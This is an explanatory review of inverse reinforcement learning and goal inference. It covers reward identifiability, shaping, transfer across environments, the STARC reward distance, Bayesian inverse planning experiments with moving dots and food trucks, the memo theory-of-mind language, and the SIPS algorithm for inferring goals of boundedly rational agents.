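*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. The 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues had already shown that a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. An observer with ideal data from such a demonstrator would therefore rank every policy correctly in the environment where the data was recorded.

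That result takes β as known. If it isn't, the scale is open too, since β only rescales the reward, but the ranking survives.

A perfect demonstrator reveals less because it never shows how the inferior options rank. If the walker's map had a third route, with 8 steps and 1 grass cell, a perfect walker would still take the dirt whether the grass penalty was 2 or 20. But the order of the other two routes would change. With a penalty of 2, the straight route scores −8 and the new one −10, while with a penalty of 20 they score −44 and −28. This order matters if the learner can't find the best policy, which reinforcement learning often fails to do on large problems. And if a perfect demonstrator always picks the same one of several equally good actions, the observer can't tell that the others are also optimal.

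Even unlimited recordings contain no evidence about anything the walker can't reach, such as lava that is only on another map.

### A reward that fits almost any behaviour

Cao and colleagues explain the remaining freedom by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on both state and action contains n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one number per state free. In the stream world, the reward has 4 numbers and the policy supplies 2, so 2 remain free.

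Their theorem identifies those free numbers as the values of the states. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose any value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then makes the policy optimal under the maximum causal entropy model and gives the states those values:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

λ is the weight on entropy, equal to 1/β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the simplest case, in which λ is 1 and every v is 0. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of its probability. If the walker crosses from the near bank 80% of the time, crossing earns log 0.8, or −0.22, and staying earns log 0.2, or −1.61. This reward fits the walker's behaviour perfectly, and it describes an agent for whom the future is always worth 0.

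A reward function with a separate number for each state and action can always be made to fit the agent's behaviour. It would fit equally well if the agent were a machine choosing actions at random with the same probabilities. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the agent has the inferred reward, or any reward. A reward built from two or three features can fail to fit, so a good fit is at least some evidence for it.

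The 2025 paper proves that if the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model, the log-probability reward still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. A well-trained clone of the demonstrator already contains the information needed for these comparisons, so recovering the exact reward is necessary only for questions about other environments or about what individual states and actions are worth.

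### Moving the reward to a new environment

Economists often settle on one reward by assuming that doing nothing earns 0. If an observer of the stream assumes that staying earns 0, only the shaped reward fits, which gives 9 for crossing over, −10 for crossing back and 0 for staying. This assumption does no harm on the old stream.

Then moss grows on the stepping stones, so half of all attempts to reach the far bank fail, though crossing back always works. The true reward still favours trying until an attempt succeeds and then staying. A machine that earns 9 for every attempt does better by going back and forth for ever, because each return loses 10 but leads to two more attempts on average. Starting from the near bank, going back and forth is worth 31, compared with 16 for staying after the first success.

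The machine would have behaved properly if the 9 had depended on arriving, since shaping still cancels when it depends on the actual change of state. But every recorded attempt succeeded, so the recordings couldn't show whether the 9 was for trying or for arriving.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ anywhere between two environments, some rewards fit the behaviour in the old environment equally well but differ as much as possible in the new one. In one of their examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where each move may drift diagonally. Two rewards both make trying to go right worth 1 on this grid, but when the grid is no longer slippery, one favours going right and the other favours going left.

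A new discount factor can cause the same problem. If the far bank has a potential of −10, the reward is −9 for crossing over, 2 for staying there and 10 for crossing back. At a discount factor of 0.9, crossing and staying is still worth 9. At 0.8 it is worth −1, so a machine with this reward never crosses, although crossing is worth 4 under the true reward. A change from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough if the potential is −100, which makes the reward for crossing −90.

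These are worst cases, and the smaller the change in discount, the more extreme the reward has to be. If the true reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple rewards, the risk may be much lower. Limiting rewards to states and actions rules out redistribution, but it still allows a reward of 9 per attempt. AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, restricts the reward further by making it depend on the state alone, which helps only if the true reward also depends only on the state.

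### Learning from several environments

Watching people in more than one environment can remove much of this freedom. Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different transitions, can identify a reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, write the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold the action's transition probabilities in the two environments. Stack the rows for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if:

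rank = 2n − 1

Each of the two environments leaves n state values free, which makes 2n unknowns. Both sets of values must produce the same reward, and the rank is the number of unknowns this requirement settles. The test succeeds if the rank is 2n − 1, which leaves only the constant that no behaviour in these never-ending problems can reveal. On the stream, observing the walker at discounts of 0.9 and 0.8 gives a rank of 3, so the test succeeds. Rolland and colleagues also ran it on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed.

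However many environments are observed, the test fails if the state includes something, such as the weather, that the demonstrator can't influence and that changes independently of everything else. The demonstrator gets a bonus for sunny days whatever it does, so the bonus never affects its choices and doesn't need to be known for planning. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition under which every reward that fits the observed environments also produces the right policy in a new one. In a windy grid with 400 states, observing demonstrators under four wind patterns was enough to plan for other patterns, though not to identify the reward.

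Assuming that the reward depends on known features can also help identify it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, behaviour in two environments was not enough to identify the reward. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the test showed that they could recover the exact weights.

All this assumes that the demonstrators share one reward and that the observer knows the transitions accurately. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for an observer who can also set up any environment. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

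Asking people to compare short pieces of behaviour is another way to remove the ambiguity caused by shaping. Skalse and colleagues proved that if people's answers follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition. People's errors are useful because their frequency shows how much better one piece is than another, while answers without errors would give only the order.

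### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When researchers test an inference method on a known reward, they need to measure how close the inferred reward is to the true one. The size of the difference between the two doesn't work as a measure. Rewards of 1 and 100 for the far bank differ greatly but rank all policies the same way, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 differ very little but rank them in opposite orders.

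Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) introduced a better measure in *STARC*, short for standardised reward comparison. It has three steps:

1. Remove shaping and redistribution. One way is to choose any fixed policy, compute the value V of each state under it, and replace R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states.
2. Divide the result by its length, which removes the scale. (A reward that has become 0 everywhere stays as it is.)
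3. Measure the distance between the two results and halve it, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

If the fixed policy on the stream is always to stay, step 1 turns the original reward into 9 for crossing over, −10 for crossing back and 0 for staying. The version with the toll of 9 gives the same numbers, so its distance from the original is 0. If there is a real penalty of 5 for crossing in either direction, the numbers for crossing become 4 and −15, and the distance is 0.23. Reversing the sign of the original reward gives a distance of 1.

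A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies alike. For larger distances, suppose R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. With J₁ for a policy's expected total under R₁, the loss from switching to π₂ has a limit:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance

The distance between two rewards under a STARC metric gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, so that loss is small if and only if the distance is small. The upper bound includes a constant, U, that is fixed for the environment. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC metric, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures.

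Estimates from samples can be much less accurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order. The distance also depends on the transitions and the discount, so an observer who plans to use a reward in a new environment should measure the distance there.

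### Choosing when several rewards remain

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit the evidence the feasible set. Most methods pick one of them, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the action or answer x with the smallest worst-case loss:

minimise over x: the largest loss L(r, x) for any feasible reward r

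In the earlier example, knowing a whole policy on the walker's map narrowed the grass penalty to between 1 and 4. With the 9-step detour, crossing the grass loses 3 if the penalty is 4, and taking the detour loses 3 if it is 1. Tossing a coin at the fork gives a worst-case expected loss of 1.5, the lowest of any policy. Lazzati and Metelli call this number the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. For the original map it is 0, because the dirt route is optimal for every penalty in the range.

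If the task is to report a reward, the safest one to report may not fit the evidence, just as the centre of a ring is not on the ring.

This approach needs no prior, which helps when nobody can justify one. But it gives a far-fetched reward as much influence as a likely one. If the feasible set includes rewards like the 90-point toll, guarding against all of them may leave few useful actions.

### Before using an inferred reward

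The checklist assumes the behavioural model is right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

| Question | When an inferred reward can answer it |
|---|---|
| What is the best policy in the same environment? | With enough data from a Boltzmann or maximum entropy demonstrator, or from a perfect one who uses every optimal action |
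| Which of two inferior policies is better there? | With enough data from a Boltzmann or maximum entropy demonstrator, but usually not from a perfect one |
| What is the best policy if the discount changes or actions have new results? | With recordings from several environments that pass the test for the new one, or with well-founded limits on the form of the reward |
| How much is one state or action worth in itself? | With an outside assumption that fixes the zero and the scale, as well as evidence or assumptions that rule out shaping |
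| How does the person feel about something the recordings never reached? | Only through the prior, or through features it shares with things they did reach |
| Does the agent really have this reward? | Never from a good fit alone, though correct predictions in new environments are evidence for it |

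## Inferring a person's goal from one episode

Much of the ambiguity in inferring a reward function disappears when the observer only wants to know where someone is going. If the observer knows the costs of walking and there are three possible destinations, only three hypotheses remain, and part of one walk may be enough to choose among them. People make such inferences all the time. Baker and colleagues open their 2009 paper with a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. An onlooker might think she is behaving erratically, has changed her mind, or has just finished an errand and is hurrying to the next.

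Inverse planning is a mathematical account of how an onlooker infers a person's goal from their actions. It mainly assumes that people act roughly efficiently, so a goal explains someone's actions well if those actions are a sensible way to reach it. Even infants seem to expect this efficiency. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others, infants aged six to twelve months expected simple moving shapes to take the most efficient route to a goal, including when the surroundings changed.

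### Applying Bayes' rule to goals

The agents in the 2009 model move on a grid. Moving straight or standing still costs 1, and moving diagonally costs √2, until the agent reaches its goal. The agent chooses each action by the Boltzmann formula, with Q-values that depend on its goal, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible goal. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) had already used the same method.

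Suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between an agent and two destinations, A and B. An agent bound for A can go through the gap or round the wall in the same number of steps. For an agent bound for B, going round takes two more steps than going through the gap. If β is 1, an agent bound for A goes round with probability 0.5, and an agent bound for B goes round with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.12. An observer who starts with even odds and sees the agent go round puts the probability that the agent is bound for A at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12), or 0.81.

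Without the gap, both agents would have to go round, and the probability would stay at 0.5. The path is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the shortcut the agent did not take.

### Goals that change and goals with stops on the way

If the agent then turns towards B, the observer has to reconcile the new step with the earlier detour. Baker and colleagues compared four sets of assumptions:

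- **Single goal.** The agent pursues one goal throughout, and any inefficient step is an error.
- **Changing goals.** The agent usually keeps its goal but has some chance of changing it after each step.
- **Subgoals.** The agent may want to pass through another spot before going to its final goal.
- **Last movement.** The goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved towards, and earlier steps don't matter.

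The last one is a simple heuristic, included to test whether people need to consider the whole path. Mathematically, it is the changing-goals model with a goal that can change arbitrarily after every step.

To see how the predictions differ, suppose a step towards the wrong destination costs two extra steps. In the changing-goals model, give the agent one chance in four of switching between A and B after it has gone round the wall. The probability that the agent is bound for A is then:

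| Model | If the next step suits A and B equally | If the next step is towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Changing goals | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Last movement | 0.50 | 0.12 |

A step that suits both destinations distinguishes the models well. Under the first two models, the detour still makes A more likely, but the heuristic has already discarded the detour.

### Three experiments with moving dots

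In Experiment 1, 16 participants watched animations of a small circle moving through a maze with three marked goals. The researchers told them that the circles were intelligent aliens. A wall, either solid or with a gap, stood in the way. Each animation paused before the alien reached a goal, and participants picked the most likely goal, then rated how likely the other two were compared with it. The 99 animations differed in the position of one goal, the wall, the path and the moment of the pause.

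Experiment 2 used 95 stimuli and 16 new participants, who saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it.

Experiment 3 asked 23 participants to predict behaviour. They saw an alien travel to the same marked goal up to four times, sometimes by a route that bent at the same spot each time. They then rated which of two paths it would take from a new starting point, a direct one or one through that spot. To make such predictions, the model averages over goals:

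P(new actions | old actions) = Σ P(new actions | goal) × P(goal | old actions)

The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average ratings. The correlations are cross-validated so that a model doesn't score higher merely because it has more parameters to adjust.

| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: next path |
|---|---|---|---|
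| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the best model in Experiment 1. The difference of 0.01 was statistically significant, but by itself it is weak evidence that people invert a model of planning. All four models made similar predictions on most stimuli, because when an alien heads straight for one goal, its latest step and its whole path point to the same place.

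The stronger evidence comes from the tenth and eleventh steps of trials where the wall had a gap. By the tenth step, the alien's recent movement was equally consistent with goals A and B. If it had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic gave them about equal probability. Participants went on favouring A if the eleventh step was also ambiguous, but switched to B at once if it pointed clearly to B. The changing-goals model matched both patterns. After a step towards B, the single-goal model still gave A the higher probability, and the subgoal model raised B's probability only slightly. All the stimuli on which the heuristic was badly wrong came from these trials.

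In Experiment 2, the single-goal and subgoal models fitted poorly because they must infer the same goal at every point on a path. Participants' answers changed along the path, and by the end they favoured the goal suggested by its last part. The changing-goals model fitted best with a lower β and a higher chance of switching than in Experiment 1, so participants seem to have expected the aliens to behave more erratically. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go.

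In Experiment 3, the single-goal model always predicted the direct path. The changing-goals model, which had to be extended to make predictions in this experiment, treated each bend in a path as a change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes in future. Only the subgoal model could learn that an alien regularly stopped at a particular place.

An observer could explain any path perfectly by inventing enough subgoals, so the model gives a goal that includes a stop along the way a lower prior probability than a simple one, which the evidence has to outweigh. One small bend on the way home could be chance, but someone who passes the same shop from several starting points probably means to go there. Consistent with this, participants' ratings favoured a stop more strongly when it required a longer detour and when several paths passed through the same place.

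The changing-goals model matched people's ratings best in Experiments 1 and 2, but the subgoal model did so in Experiment 3. To investigate how people choose between kinds of goal, Baker and colleagues calculated how well each model explained the aliens' paths, without using the ratings. In each experiment, the model that best matched the ratings also explained the paths best. People may therefore infer from the behaviour they see which kind of goal to consider. The heuristic explained the paths worst of all four models in Experiment 1, despite its 0.96 correlation with the ratings.

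The participants were small groups from one university's volunteer pool, who judged dots in simple mazes under instructions to treat the dots as agents. The models also received the exact costs of movement, which the participants weren't told. A correlation with average ratings doesn't show how any one person reached a judgement, since some participants could have relied on the last movement and others on the whole path.

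### Inferring beliefs and desires together

All four models assume that the agent knows the whole map, but people often act on incomplete or false beliefs. The same action can then have several explanations. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to such cases.

In one example, a hungry student leaves an office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then goes back to the Korean truck.

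If the student never errs, their order of preference must be Mexican, Korean, Lebanese. They would walk past the Korean truck only if they preferred another truck, and turn back only if they preferred Korean food to Lebanese. The favourite must therefore be the Mexican truck, which is not on campus. The student must also have thought there was a fair chance of finding it behind the building, or the walk would not have been worth the effort. A model that limits possible goals to objects on the map could not infer that the Mexican truck is the favourite.

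To represent what the student doesn't know, the researchers used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state and keeps probabilities for the rest. For a single action, the inference is:

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The rightmost terms are the observer's prior probabilities for the student's initial beliefs B₀, the student's desires D and the situation S. The next term to the left gives what the student sees, P, which is whatever lies in the line of sight. The student then updates the initial beliefs to B₁ by Bayes' rule and chooses an action A by the Boltzmann formula. B stands for B₀ and B₁ together. The full model repeats these steps along the whole path.

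In the first experiment, 16 participants rated how much a student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the far spot. The researchers analysed 73 scenarios and left out another five because no rational agent would have taken the paths shown. They compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the student already knew where every truck was, one assumed that walking took no effort, and one predicted the ratings directly from the direction of movement.

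In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online knew the student's preferences but not where the food carts were. The student liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and the Afghani and Burmese carts could each be closed. Participants had to infer the carts' positions from 19 paths. In one, the student looked at the north spot, then the west spot, then returned to the north. Participants concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. The student evidently hoped for something better than the northern cart, and would have checked the east too if the Afghani cart had not been in the west, where it was closed.

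| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart positions (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement model predicted judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, though it needed ten weights fitted to the ratings and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters. It did much worse on desires and on the positions of the carts, even with 48 fitted weights in the second experiment. The full model's advantage is that it uses one set of assumptions for all three kinds of judgement.

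The model tracks people's judgments about desires less finely than the 0.91 implies. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Nearly all the agreement on desires came from differences between types. Within a type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to the small variations in people's desire ratings, but they captured some of the variation in belief ratings.

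Baker and colleagues also leave open how people infer beliefs and desires. Their program evaluates every combination of the two at once, but people might get similar answers with less computation, for example by estimating the desires first and then working out the beliefs.

### Building a model for each new situation

The maze and food-truck models each cover one kind of situation, and a researcher had to supply the goals, the map and the rules of movement. People can apply the same understanding of others to a chess game or a surprise party. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) argue that no model of a single situation can represent this general ability, which psychologists call a theory of mind. They point out that the food-truck program mixes code for calculating beliefs and choices with code for walking distances and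 brick walls.

Instead, they propose representing a theory of mind as a domain-specific language, a small programming language built for one type of work, as SQL is for searching databases. Their example, memo, is for programming models of people who reason about each other. Its basic instructions include "knows", "thinks", "wants", "chooses" and "observes", and its compiler handles the Bayesian updating and noisy choice. The programmer supplies facts about the particular world separately, in Python.

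Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he will choose. She can go to the bar where she is most likely to find him, but she can't base her choice on where he actually is. In a general language for probability models, a programmer can easily let her do so by mistake, and the program then predicts that they will almost certainly meet. The memo compiler rejects that program. Chandra and colleagues regard such restrictions as the content of the theory, because they rule out models in which people act on information they don't have.

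They also rebuilt the food-truck model in memo and connected memo to a physics simulator. When an agent jumps over a hidden space, the combined program infers that there is probably a wall there, since jumping takes more effort than walking. In another demonstration, a large language model turns a short story into a memo program. In one story, Travis lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus. The program infers that Travis probably doesn't think the friend is at nearby Irvine. The language model also supplied the numbers for how convenient each form of travel is for each campus, so the conclusion depends on them as well as on the Bayesian calculation.

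Changing the memo language gives a different theory of mind. Three-year-olds who find a pencil in a candy box usually predict that a friend outside will also expect a pencil. Chandra and colleagues remove "thinks" and "observes" from memo but keep "knows", and the reduced language gives the same answer as the children because it can't represent a false belief. This is weak evidence that children fail for the same reason, since the researchers designed the reduced language on that assumption. More interestingly, the reduced language can still represent other people's desires, which children also understand earlier than false beliefs.

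The paper supports its proposal with worked examples and earlier findings, and reports no new experiment on people. It does not present memo as the best possible model of an adult's theory of mind, and it leaves open whether knowledge of things like personality or social groups belongs in such a language. For goal inference, the proposal mainly addresses where the hypotheses come from. An observer needs a list of possible goals and relevant facts before applying Bayes' rule, and the maze experiments gave participants both.

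### The relation to inverse reinforcement learning

Jara-Ettinger's *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* reviews the idea that people predict actions by simulating a reinforcement learning model with assumed beliefs and desires, and infer mental states by inverting that model. A goal in the 2009 model is a reward function that gives a negative reward for each step until the agent arrives and 0 afterwards. Inferring a single goal, the simplest version of inverse planning, is therefore Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a prior that allows only a few reward functions, one for each destination.

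The extensions differ from standard inverse reinforcement learning. If the agent's goal changes, the reward changes during the episode. If the agent has a subgoal, the reward for heading to the final destination depends on whether it has already made its stop, so the state has to include whether it has stopped. Inferring the agent's beliefs means dropping the assumption that it knows the world model.

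Restricting the hypotheses fixes the costs in advance, so the reward can no longer be rescaled or shaped. Two goals are then indistinguishable only if they lead to the same actions. But the agent's true goal may not be among the hypotheses. If the agent went round the wall to meet a friend at an unmarked spot, an observer who considers only A and B would still assign A a probability of 0.81.

The difference in practice is clearest in two studies of route choice, the maze study and the earlier study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh:

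| | Aliens in a maze (inverse planning) | Taxi drivers (inverse reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | The cost of every step | The destination of every trip |
| Inferred | Which of three places the alien is heading for | Weights on 22 features of roads and turns |
| Evidence for one inference | Part of one path, at most 16 steps | About 1,850 whole trips |
| Starting assumptions | A short list of goals, with a set chance of changes or stops | All weights possible, and the same for every trip |
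| Measure of success | Agreement with people's ratings | Share of new routes predicted correctly |

An observer who sees only a few steps needs strong assumptions about the goal, while one who sees thousands of trips can infer far more of the reward from the data. The two methods also work well in sequence. For example, the taxi drivers' inferred preferences helped to predict where an unfinished trip would end.

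Some models infer a goal and part of the reward at the same time. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, studied scenes in which a large agent might want to reach a flower or a tree, or to help or hinder a small agent with a goal of its own. The reward for a helper or hinderer is:

reward = ρ × (expected reward of the small agent) − cost of the large agent's action

A helper has a positive ρ and a hinderer a negative one. The observer must infer the large agent's goal without knowing how much it cares about the other agent or how far from an object its reward extends, so the model averages over a range of values for both. Across 96 stimuli, its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the judgements of 20 adults, compared with 0.77 for a model fitted to ten visual cues. The inverse planning model's correlations were 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. The same rule covered actions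 that look quite different on screen, such as pushing someone towards a flower, moving a boulder out of the way and stepping aside.

### Predicting observers and being right about the agent

These correlations measure how well a model predicts what observers infer, not how often the observers are right. If observers assume that people act efficiently and the model is built on the same assumption, its predictions will match their inferences even when that assumption leads to the wrong goal.

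For instance, if an agent heading for B goes round the wall because it hasn't noticed the gap, both infer that it is probably going to A. The food-truck model can represent an agent that doesn't know what is behind a building, but only because its designers included that possibility.

In their 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues acknowledge the difference between how observers expect people to act and how people do act. They think people may plan well when walking towards food or other nearby rewards, so observers who assume efficiency would usually make correct inferences. But observers may make the same assumption about decisions that people make badly. A model in which observers expect rational behaviour could then be accurate even when the people they observe don't act rationally.

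A model that reproduces observers' mistakes is a success for a psychologist who wants to explain human judgement, but a machine meant to assist someone would help with the wrong thing if it made the same mistakes. Testing such a machine requires an independent record of the person's goal, such as the address where a taxi trip ended or what the person said beforehand.

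## Inferring goals while a plan unfolds and may fail

People usually need help before they have finished a task, and often because their plan is bad. A machine that helps them has to infer the goal from the first few steps, even if those steps won't achieve it. Toddlers can do this. In experiments by Warneken and Tomasello, 18-month-olds offered help to adults after watching them try something and fail.

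The methods described so far have trouble with such cases. A Boltzmann-rational agent may slip at any step, but it chooses each step knowing the value of every option, so it rarely follows a bad plan for long. The observer also needs those values for every possible goal before the agent moves. Computing them is easy in a small maze, but one of the test problems in this section has about 10³⁰ states.

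### Using a planner to recognise a plan

One way to reduce the work is to run an ordinary planner, a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions from a known starting point to a goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, kept only the goals for which the observed actions fitted an optimal plan, so a single wasted step could rule out the true goal. Their second version, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), gives each goal a probability. It runs the planner twice per goal, once for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and once for the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood of the observations O under the goal G is:

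P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

In the maze example from the previous section, where an agent went round a wall instead of through the gap, Δ is 0 for destination A and 2 for B. If β is 1 and the two destinations were equally likely beforehand, the formula again gives A a probability of 0.81.

The method assumes that actions have deterministic results and that both agent and observer know the full starting situation. It also handles failed plans poorly. Suppose someone wants the treasure behind one door but uses up their only key on another. No plan that includes this action can reach the treasure, so the method assigns that goal an infinite cost and a probability of 0.

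### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, attribute the agent's mistakes to its planning. Their agent plans a short way ahead, carries out that partial plan, then plans again. Their main example is a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which an agent wants one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once.

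To plan, the agent examines possible future states one at a time. It prefers states with a low value of f, which is the cost of reaching the state plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The preference is noisy:

P(examine s next) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

A higher γ makes the search more random. The agent also has a random search budget, the number of states it examines before it stops, which averages 38 with the settings in the main tests. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the state it selected last. It plans again only when it reaches the end of its partial plan or something unexpected happens. An agent like this can easily waste a key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without noticing a second door behind the first.

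The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a set of guesses called particles, each consisting of one possible goal and one partial plan for reaching it.

1. **Start.** Draw the particles' goals from the prior. Their plans are empty.
2. **Extend.** When a new observation arrives, check whether each particle's plan reaches that far. If it doesn't, run the noisy planner with a fresh random budget to lengthen it.
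3. **Reweight.** Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if the agent were following that particle's plan.
4. **Resample.** If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new collection in proportion to the weights. Poor guesses tend to disappear and good ones get copied.
5. **Rejuvenate.** After resampling, propose changes to the particles. One kind of change swaps in a goal close to the agent's present position. The other replans from around the moment when the particle's plan and the observed path parted. A random accept-or-reject rule keeps these changes from distorting the posterior.
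6. **Repeat** from step 2.

The probability of a goal is its particles' share of the total weight. Suppose each gem starts with 10 particles and the agent picks up a key. If 6 of the plans for the blue gem include this step, 2 of the plans for the yellow gem do, and none for the red gem do, the probabilities become about 75%, 25% and 0%. Rejuvenation can reintroduce the red gem as a possible goal if later steps suggest it.

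The algorithm saves computation because it plans only slightly further than the agent has gone. It can also explain failure, since a partial plan doesn't have to lead to the goal.

### Accuracy and speed

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through the puzzle, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a Boltzmann-rational agent. On one path, the agent collected a key and then turned back for another. People and SIPS both rated the yellow gem as the most likely goal at first, then switched to the blue one when the agent turned back. Bayesian IRL still rated the yellow gem as most likely, because the agent it assumes can easily undo earlier steps through random slips. Eight people are too few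 to establish how well SIPS matches human judgement in general.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested accuracy on four problems: the gem puzzle, a taxi carrying a passenger across a grid, an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and a hacker attacking servers. Bayesian IRL could not fully solve most of these problems, so they added an "oracle" version that was given the recorded paths in advance and concentrated its computation on the states along them. This version would not work on a plan still in progress, but it is a useful benchmark. The table gives the share of cases in which the true goal ranked first after a quarter and after three quarters of the path, with the average computing time per step in brackets.

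| Problem | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 0.53, 0.67 (2.55 s) | 0.33, 0.92 (0.16 s) | 0.42, 0.86 (0.12 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals) | 0.74, 0.74 (0.86 s) | 0.33, 0.33 (154 s) | 0.44, 0.80 (7.01 s) |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 0.78, 0.91 (4.15 s) | 0.42, 0.56 (63.6 s) | 0.73, 0.96 (2.12 s) |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | 0.65, 0.87 (28.0 s) | 0.05, 0.05 (1,069 s) | 0.94, 1.00 (6.00 s) |

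SIPS was much faster and more accurate than ordinary Bayesian IRL on every problem except the taxi problem, which has only 125 states. Late in the path, the oracle ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS on every problem, and on Intrusion Detection it did so from the start.

The oracle was much less confident than SIPS, though. Three quarters of the way through the gem puzzle, it ranked the right gem first in 80% of cases but gave it an average probability of only 0.42, not far above the 0.33 of a blind guess. Halfway through Block Words, SIPS gave the true word a probability of 0.83 and the oracle gave it 0.29. A helper who waits until they are reasonably confident could therefore act earlier with SIPS. SIPS is more confident because it models the agent as random when planning but then sticking to the plan, so a few steps can reveal a lot.

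The tests favoured SIPS because its own model of the agent, with the same settings, had generated the inefficient paths. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tried it on paths from other sources. Five people produced 30 paths each. After seeing three quarters of a path, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem puzzle and 73% in Block Words. It did worse on agents that gave up searching very early (53% in the gem puzzle) and better on agents that judged distance more accurately than it assumed (90%).

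### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) distinguish mistaken actions from mistaken plans. They give the example of someone who leaves the house without their keys. If the person turns back after one step, they may have taken that step by accident, but if they get as far as the bus stop, they probably forgot the keys when planning the trip. They added two kinds of error to the SIPS agent. At each step, the agent has a small chance of doing something other than what it planned and a small chance of confusing its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". The agent may later correct the confusion, and the observer has to infer its original goal.

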